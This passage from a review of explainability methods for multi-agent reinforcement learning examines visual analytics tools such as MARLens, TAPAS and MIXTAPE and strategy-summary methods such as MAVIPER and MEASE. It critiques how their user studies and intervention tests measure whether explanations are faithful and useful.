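Zhang and colleagues use the two trees more convincingly in another case. In a test episode, a few west–east cars got stuck on the road from A1 to B1 while B1 kept serving north–south traffic. B1's actor tree tested the number of cars on its other west–east entrance, which was empty, and ignored the road with the stuck cars. The tree therefore explains the action by something the actor observes. B1's critic gave the action a high value and also ignored the stuck cars, which suggests why training had not corrected the fault.

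The expert recommended adding waiting time to the reward or limiting how long a light can stay green. Both are sensible, but the paper does not report retraining the agents with either. Because the trees only approximate the networks, it would also be worth moving a few simulated cars onto the ignored road and checking whether B1's choice stays the same.

### What the ratings measure

All six experts who tested MARLens had also helped to define its requirements. Each had a short tutorial, about an hour with the system and then an interview of about 30 minutes. They found it useful for following training and comparing agents' strategies, and several particularly liked its help with abnormal episodes. One wanted the symbols for an agent's state to look more like a real junction. Their approval is good evidence that the system meets the needs they described, but not that other engineers would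 reach correct conclusions with it.

The separate user study is also small. The participant section lists ten people, nine master's students and one doctoral student in traffic engineering, although the introduction to the evaluation gives the number as 12. After a 20-minute demonstration, the participants described how training had progressed, explored the last episode and the relationships between its agents, and explained a decision of their choice. They then rated statements about the system from 1 to 7, and every statement averaged above 5.7.

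The ratings show that participants liked the system and felt they understood it. The study did not score their explanations, so participants who attributed A0's choice to A1's current light could still have rated their own understanding as high as possible. A more informative question would have been whether A0 would have acted differently if A1's light had been red and nothing A0 observed had changed. The correct answer is no, and answering yes would show that the critic's tree had misled the user.

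Zhang and colleagues explain that they had no directly comparable system to test MARLens against. A study can still use another baseline, as Boggess and colleagues did when they compared their method with separate graphs of each agent placed side by side. A natural baseline for MARLens would be a version without the chords and the critic's tree. This comparison would show whether the parts designed for several agents help users find faults they would otherwise miss.

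The network of four junctions is also much smaller than a city's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more agents would need better designs, although the ring has room for some more arcs. The chord diagram reduces clutter by showing only the chords of the agent under the mouse pointer, but this hides chains of influence that run through several agents.

### Thousands of flights

Valle, Lema and colleagues describe prototypes from TAPAS, a European research project on air traffic management, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. One prototype had to deal with large numbers of flights from the start. It plans the next day's traffic in Spanish airspace so that no sector receives many more aircraft than its controllers can handle. A sector becomes a "hotspot" when demand exceeds 110 percent of its capacity.

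Each flight is an agent, and a busy day has about 7,000 of them. At every ten-minute step of a simulated day, a flight that has not yet departed can add between 0 and 10 minutes to its delay, up to a set maximum. All flights use copies of one Q-network. After the flights choose their added delays, the simulator recalculates demand in every sector, because delaying a flight can remove one hotspot and create another later.

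The main overview is a table with a column for each sector and a row for each hour. The length of the bar in each cell shows how many flights enter the sector in that hour, and a red line marks the capacity of overloaded sectors. Shades of grey within the bars show how long the flights have been delayed. A more detailed view puts one sector in the middle, with the sectors that feed it above and those that it feeds below.

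This is a good way to display the joint behaviour of a very large team. It works because flights compete for space in the same sectors, so the number of flights in a sector matters more than which flights they are. In the corridor, too, a count of entries is enough to find the collisions. A count would not be enough for a team with specialised roles, such as one in which a wizard heals a knight, because it matters who does what.

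The system explains individual decisions using decision trees that imitate the Q-network. For a given flight and step, it lists the conditions on the tree's path to the chosen delay. It can also list the conditions for a different delay, as arguments against the choice. The conditions typically concern how many hotspots the flight is in, when they occur and how long the flight spends in a sector.

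Each list can be accurate, but there are far too many of them. One flight accumulated a 100-minute delay through 23 decisions, each with its own list of conditions. Trees trained on one day's traffic were about 26 levels deep, so one list can have dozens of entries. The lists also describe other flights only through the hotspots those flights create. A flight that was in no hotspot at the start may be delayed because delays to other flights created a new one. Its list would include the new hotspot but not the earlier decisions that caused it.

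Operational staff from Spain's air navigation service tested the prototype for three days on some of the busiest traffic of 2019. Valle and colleagues watched them work, gave them questionnaires and discussed each exercise with them afterwards. The operators found that the visual analytics tool helped them keep track of the situation, but that the explanations were sometimes obscure and too detailed for everyday work. They thought the detail would be more useful for training and certification. They also wanted an explanation of the joint result, showing the effects of a solution on each sector instead of each flight, with summary figures such as the number of flights affected.

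In one exercise, operators decided whether to apply the delays the system proposed. A single proposal could address hotspots in several sectors, and operators could only accept or reject it as a whole. This restriction is a consequence of joint behaviour, since a delay that makes sense as part of a plan may be pointless or harmful without the rest. A useful display would show which delays depend on one another, so that operators could safely accept part of a plan.

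The operators also thought that fully automatic planning was feasible with few explanations if the system worked well. They already trust CASA, the European algorithm that allocates delays today, although they cannot see how it reaches its results. This trust is reasonable for a tool with a long record of use, but it would not help them notice when a new system first went wrong. The trial recorded only the operators' opinions of the explanations and did not test whether the explanations helped them spot bad plans.

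### Training runs, snakes and battles

MADDPGViz (2023), by Shi and three colleagues, focuses on training. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a system for analysing how agents learn in a two-dimensional world where they communicate about their surroundings. They criticise both MADDPGViz and the air traffic tool for showing data collected during training without revealing how the agents make decisions. This criticism is mistaken about the air traffic tool, whose trees give reasons for each flight's delay.

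For agents that communicate, data recorded during training can show, for example, when their messages began to vary with what they observed, but not whether other agents used those messages.

MARLViz, which Lee and colleagues built for a snake game, lets users compare agents after training. They presented it as a conference poster in 2024 and published a short paper in 2025. Their 216 agents came from 72 scenarios, an average of three per scenario, with different game modes, numbers of snakes and rewards. Users can compare all 216 agents, but most of them never played in the same game.

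MARLViz uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, to reduce each agent's actions to a short list of numbers. It plots each list as a point, and agents with similar behaviour form clusters. When the user selects a cluster, other charts show the settings its agents trained under, how often they turned or went straight, and what they earned rewards for. Lee and colleagues found that the agents in a cluster tended to share settings. They also found that snakes ate more fruit and covered more of the map in scenarios where they mostly went straight than in scenarios where they turned more.

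The comparison quickly shows which settings go with which behaviour, but it is harder to tell why. The number of snakes is one of the settings, and a crowded map forces any snake to turn more often. Two snakes with the same policy could therefore end up in different clusters because one played on a more crowded map. Placing copies of one trained snake in both crowded and empty games would separate the effect of training from the effect of the other snakes.

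MARLViz shows interactions with a heat map of the snakes' paths in one scenario, with a colour for each snake and stronger colour where it spent more time. The map adds up the whole episode, so two snakes that crossed a square at the same moment look the same as two that crossed it a minute apart. This is a serious omission for a game about avoiding collisions, though a line chart of rewards and events over time partly makes up for it. The paper describes only the developers' own use of the system and reports no user study.

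The software company Kitware describes a more ambitious system, MIXTAPE, on its website. Kitware developed it with Penn State University under a US Army research programme and has released the core components as open source. MIXTAPE works with several training algorithms, including MAPPO, and various environments, including StarCraft II battles on maps generated from real terrain. Users can watch two episodes side by side, with charts of the rewards and of coordination between agents.

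One of these charts splits the reward by objective. In a battle where units must both fight and reach a location, it shows when the agents gained reward from each objective. This helps explain the team's priorities, but it does not assign credit to individual agents. If the corridor's reward of 4 consisted of 5 for a crossing and −1 for the time taken, the chart would show those two parts but not how much A and B each contributed.

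MIXTAPE also represents policies as state machines, which are diagrams of a few situations with arrows for the moves between them. Kitware reports that these diagrams were particularly useful for understanding failures. A diagram of one agent can be small, but if five agents each have three situations, there are 243 possible combinations, and a failure may occur in only one of them.

MIXTAPE looks for coordination by grouping agents whose networks are active in similar patterns, extending a method from earlier research on the brain activity of pairs of people. Similar activity can be a useful clue, but agents that share a network and see the same enemy will also be active in similar ways without coordinating. Kitware could check for this by pairing one agent's activity with a teammate's from a different episode that had similar enemies. If the similarity remained, the agents' similar views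 of the battle would probably explain it.

All of this information comes from Kitware, MIXTAPE's developer. Kitware says its development process includes controlled user studies but gives no results from them, so it is still unclear whether MIXTAPE is useful to engineers or military planners.

### Comparing the systems

The table lists the air traffic prototype as TAPAS and also includes the Pommerman study by Agarwal and colleagues. A dash means that the accounts above do not mention the feature. TAPAS comes closest to measuring influence by intervention, because operators can try out a measure in a connected planning tool and see how demand would change. None of the systems is known to divide a shared reward among the agents that earned it.

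| System | Joint behaviour | Influence | Change during training | Credit | Agents shown | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLens | Lights on a shared time axis; replay | Chords based on feature scores | Comparison of training episodes | Each agent's own reward | 4 | Three expert case studies, six interviews, ratings by 10 users |
| MADDPGViz | — | — | Main subject | — | — | — |
| TAPAS | Flights per sector and hour | What-if queries about demand | — | Delay of each flight, not its contribution | About 7,000 | Three-day trial with operators |
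| MARLViz | Paths added up over an episode | — | None; compares trained agents | Rewards earned, by type | 216 in the overview | Developers' own example |
| MIXTAPE | Two replays side by side | Similar network activity | Comparison of training runs | Reward by objective, not by agent | Varies | User studies mentioned without results |
| Pommerman study | Behaviour counts for each team | Correlations between behaviours | 12 checkpoints against a fixed opponent | — | 4, in two teams | Developers' own example |

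## Summaries of team strategy and tests of whether they help

Most of the systems in the table above leave the user to work out the team's strategy from maps, bands and replays. Other methods try to state the strategy directly, as decision trees, a chart of who does which task, or a timetable of joint moves. Such a summary may be wrong about what drives the agents or too complicated for anyone to use, and checking for one fault does not rule out the other.

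### Decision trees that have to work together

VIPER, a method from 2018, turns a single agent's network into a decision tree. In each round, the current tree controls the agent, the network labels each situation with the action it would choose, and the method trains a new tree on all the situations collected so far. Situations where a wrong action would reduce the reward most get more weight. After many rounds, the method keeps the tree that performs best.

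*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts this to teams in two ways. IVIPER extracts one agent's tree at a time while the other agents keep their networks. MAVIPER extracts all the trees together, adding a level to each in turn and predicting what the other trees will do once complete. It drops training examples in which too few of the other trees would act correctly, because one agent's correct action may be worth little if its partners act wrongly.

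In the clearest test, two defenders guard two targets against an adversary that does not know which target is real. The defenders succeed only if they cover both targets at once. Both methods beat simpler ways of fitting trees when a tree replaced just one defender, but IVIPER's separately extracted trees fell behind when trees replaced both. With trees four levels deep, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in 77 percent of episodes and IVIPER's in 33 percent, averaged over several kinds of adversary.

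Milani and colleagues then checked which inputs the trees relied on. Each of MAVIPER's defenders depended mostly on the position of a different target, while both of IVIPER's defenders depended mostly on the position of the real target, so the separately extracted trees had lost the division of labour. This was probably because each tree was extracted while its partner was still a network, which could cover whichever target the tree left open. Running the trees together as a team could reveal this fault in any tool that fits one tree per agent, including MARLens.

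In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) added two simulated road corridors in German cities and found that joint extraction is not always better. Their method, HYDRAVIPER, fits each tree separately but trains all of them on situations that matter to the whole team. Lower figures are better throughout the table.

| Task and measure | Original networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
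|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three targets, total penalty | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Cologne, three junctions, queue length | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt, seven junctions, queue length | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

MAVIPER had the longest average queues in both cities, although its margins of error overlap with IVIPER's. On the task with three targets, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's performance with 206 seconds of computation instead of 21,189, so choosing the right shared examples may be enough to preserve much of the coordination.

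The traffic results also show why good performance is weak evidence of faithfulness. HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues than the networks they imitated, so they must sometimes have acted differently. This does not matter if the trees replace the networks, which is the intended use in both papers, because anyone reading the trees is then reading the policy itself. But engineers who keep the networks need to know how often the trees agree with them, and on which decisions.

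Neither paper tested whether people understand the trees. A tree with six levels has at most 64 end points, which is manageable, but the reader still has to work out how several trees combine in play.

### Charts of who does what, and in what order

An early alternative was to describe a team by the tasks it completes. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) reduced each moment of recorded play to yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has found a victim. They counted how often each combination of features followed another and found the most probable route from the start of the mission to its end. Their chart of that route has a row for each robot and a column for each step at which a task is completed. When robots cooperate on a task, it appears in the same column for each of them. In one mission, a drone and a ground robot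 rescue a victim, two ground robots clear an obstacle, and the drone puts out a fire.

The team's most probable route may still be uncommon. In a mission with four robots, that route passed through 23 states. If each of the 22 moves between them had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole route in only about 10 percent of episodes, though other routes might produce the same chart. The chart should therefore include how often the team's behavior matches it.

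Boggess and colleagues also generated answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" Their method compares states where the action occurs with states where it does not, and finds the shortest logical rule that separates them. When applied to every feature of every robot, the method produced long rules full of irrelevant conditions and often missed the need for cooperation. They fixed this with a filter based on knowledge of the task, including which robots have to work together. The improved answers are easier to read, but some of their information about cooperation comes from the designers.

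The user study had 116 participants. They answered an average of 1.8 of two questions correctly with the charts, compared with 0.9 when they watched an animation of the same sequence. They answered 5.2 of six questions correctly with the filtered answers, compared with 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. The statistical tests appear to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave several, but such large differences would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

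The questions are a bigger concern. One asked which robots are required to remove an obstacle, and participants had to answer from a chart of a single sequence. The chart shows which robots removed it, but another robot might have done so equally well. The study therefore shows that people can read the charts more accurately than the animations, but not that they learned what the team would do in other circumstances.

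*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a system that answers questions about the order of a team's tasks. A user who sees the team's plan can propose another. For example, robots I and II could clear the obstacle before anyone fights the fire, and robot I could then rescue the victim alone. The system searches a model built from recorded runs for a path that matches the proposal. If it finds none, it runs the agents again from promising states to collect more examples. If there is still no match, it lists every reason the proposal fails. In this example, the robots must fight the fire before clearing the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.

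A "no" answer depends on how many extra runs the system tries. A "yes" answer is also less certain than the paper's proof implies, because the model's states record which robot has finished which tasks but not in what order. Suppose in some episodes the robots clear the obstacle, put out the fire and then get stuck, while in others they put out the fire, clear the obstacle and rescue the victim. Both pass through the same state after two tasks. The model therefore contains a path in which the robots clear the obstacle, put out the fire and then rescue the victim, although they never complete the tasks in that order.

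Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations by asking 88 participants whether a third plan was possible. On average, participants answered 3.1 of four questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with those of an adapted single-agent method. The single-agent method gave only the first reason for a failure, and according to the paper, participants could not answer its example question without the second. The comparison shows that people can use the extra information, but gives little evidence about how best to present it. Guessing yes or no would give a score of 2, well above 0.6, so many participants must have chosen "not sure" or drawn the wrong conclusion.

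Both methods assumed a central view of the team. Boggess and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption and built the summary from each agent's own record of its tasks. Tasks that agents complete together link the records, and arrows connect tasks whose order is known. When the order is unknown, the generated explanations use "may" instead of "must".

They compared this with showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side, which they warn can misrepresent the team. Suppose three robots share the corridor and a light shows green to one of them at random. Each robot waits in two thirds of episodes, so waiting is the most likely action for all three. Showing those actions side by side suggests that no robot ever enters, although one enters in every episode.

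Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. They worked from a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules derived from the diagrams, so the result is more direct evidence for those formats than for the diagrams. A second study, with 21 participants, found clear gains for the "must" and "may" explanations on all three types of question.

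The method works less well for larger teams. In a mission with nine robots, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so there was no most frequent one to show. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, an answer contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. That answer may accurately reflect what the records establish, but it can't be used to plan a shift.

### MEASE: a timetable of joint moves

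Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, summarise a team's strategy as a short list of joint actions and the times at which they happen. They trained teams with QMIX on two physics tasks and two StarCraft II missions, froze the policies and recorded 1,000 episodes of each. The method then works as follows:

1. It stores each event as a record of who did what and when. A self-organising network gives each distinct event its own pattern.
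2. A further layer stores whole episodes, together with whether the team won. More recent events have higher activation, which preserves their order. The matching threshold for episodes is loose, so one stored episode can blend several that differ.
3. To retrieve a strategy, the method divides the episode into intervals. For each one it averages the stored events, giving more weight to those whose times fit the interval best.
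4. It keeps only the actions that at least M agents perform in an interval, and it merges identical intervals that follow one another. Wai and colleagues set M to 2.

In the shorter StarCraft II mission, four tanks have to defeat an enemy force and reach a target. The method reduced 37,647 recorded events to 8,012 event patterns and 48 episode patterns. In one resulting strategy, which has just eight lines, the tanks back away, spread out to the north and south, back away again and advance. They then concentrate their fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn.

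This is easy to follow, and it describes the team instead of four separate tanks. But requiring two agents to do the same thing is a poor test of importance. At the corridor, A enters and B waits, so only one agent performs each action. With M set to 2, the summary would be blank even though the pair coordinated perfectly. In the StarCraft II battle where one unit drew the enemy's fire while two others attacked, the rule would keep the attack and leave out the decoy that made the attack possible.

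Setting M to 1 would keep the decoy, but also every trivial move. A better filter would keep an action if changing it altered the result, however few agents performed it. The rule also discards the agents' identities, so the published plan has tanks moving north and south in the same interval without specifying which tanks go where. The paper gives no method for turning the plan back into orders for each tank.

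### Running the explanation as a strategy

Wai and colleagues tested the plan for the shorter mission by making the tanks carry it out in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. They also altered parts of the plan to see which mattered.

| What controlled the tanks | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained QMIX agents | 93.7 |
| Extracted plan | 93.2 |
| Plan with west and north instead of south and north at step 4 | 88.1 |
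| Plan with north and west instead of west at step 8 | 69.9 |
| Plan without the spreading moves | 19.8 |

The plan won 93.2 percent of its episodes, which is about 99.5 percent of the original policy's win rate. Its average reward was slightly higher than the original's, at 19.59 compared with 19.53. The abstract's description of the result as "93% of the original MARL policy performance" is therefore misleading.

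This is strong evidence that the plan contains enough information to win the mission, but much weaker evidence about why the trained agents win. The plan is a fixed script that does not depend on what the tanks observe, whereas the QMIX agents choose their actions from their observations. The two can have the same win rate if the mission unfolds in much the same way each time, and Wai and colleagues rate its randomness as low. They report no such test for the physics tasks, where object positions are random and a fixed script would probably perform poorly.

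Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) had already found in *SMACv2* that scripts can do well in an older, widely used set of StarCraft II battles. They trained agents that received only the time step and their own number. These agents won as often as agents with full observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. A script's success may therefore be better evidence about the mission than about the policy the script came from.

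Suppose an analyst records a corridor episode in which A's light is green and extracts the script "A enters, B waits". The script earns 4 every time, as do the robots that follow the light. If the light were miswired, as in the earlier example, the script would still earn 4 but the real team would not. An engineer who trusted the script as an explanation would not know that the team depends on the light.

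The altered plans have the same limitation. They show that the script needs the spreading moves, but the trained agents might recover without them by reacting to what happens next. To test this, Wai and colleagues could stop the QMIX tanks from spreading out at step 4 and then let them act freely. They could also change the enemies' starting positions and check whether the trained agents depart from the script. The paper does not report how often the agents and the script choose the same action, though even that simple count would be informative.

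In the user study, 31 participants watched ten episodes, first without explanations and then with them. They rated six statements about the explanations, and the median scores for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. One statement was that the explanation "contains accurate information". Participants could compare the explanation with the video, but they could not judge whether it captured the agents' reasons. They were not asked to predict anything, and the paper reports no scores for the episodes without explanations.

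### Ratings, correct answers and interventions

These studies use three standards of evidence. Ratings measure whether people like an explanation and feel that they understand it. Questions with right answers measure whether people can predict what the agents will do or diagnose what went wrong. Behavioural and intervention tests compare the explanation with the agents' actual behaviour, by running the explanation in their place or by changing something and observing the result.

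Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings alone are not enough. They suggest asking people to predict an agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or find a change to the situation that would make it act differently. In tasks they share, researchers could also count how often people and agents get in each other's way. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) likewise warns that people can believe they understand a model better than they do.

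In the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues, participants answered twice as many questions correctly with the charts as with the animations, but did not rate the charts higher for understanding, reliability or trust. The ratings differed significantly only for completeness. The pattern was the same in their 2025 comparison of team summaries with separate graphs, even though participants learned their scores before giving their ratings.

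In the 2023 study, participants did not rate the fuller explanations as significantly more complete, although the alternative left out reasons they needed. Boggess and colleagues point out that participants did not know how many reasons there were. People cannot mark an explanation down for an omission they do not know about, so they could rate MEASE favourably even if a decoy were missing. The user studies of PolicyExplainer and MARLens also relied on ratings.

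| Study | Users' ratings | Users' correct answers | Behavioural or intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | No | No | Trees replace one agent or a whole team |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Trees replace a whole team |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partial: extra runs search for the proposed plan |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
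| Wai and colleagues | Yes | No | The plan replaces the trained agents |

None of these studies fully combines checking whether users answer correctly with a test on the agents. Researchers could do this by giving people a summary, describing a change to one agent or its surroundings, and asking what the whole team will do. They would then make that change in a simulator, as Shefin and colleagues did when they disturbed one agent and observed another, and compare the answers with what happened. In the corridor example, they could ask what would happen if both lights turned green. Someone who had read "A enters, B waits" would predict a smooth crossing, while someone who had read "a robot enters when its light is green" would correctly predict a collision.
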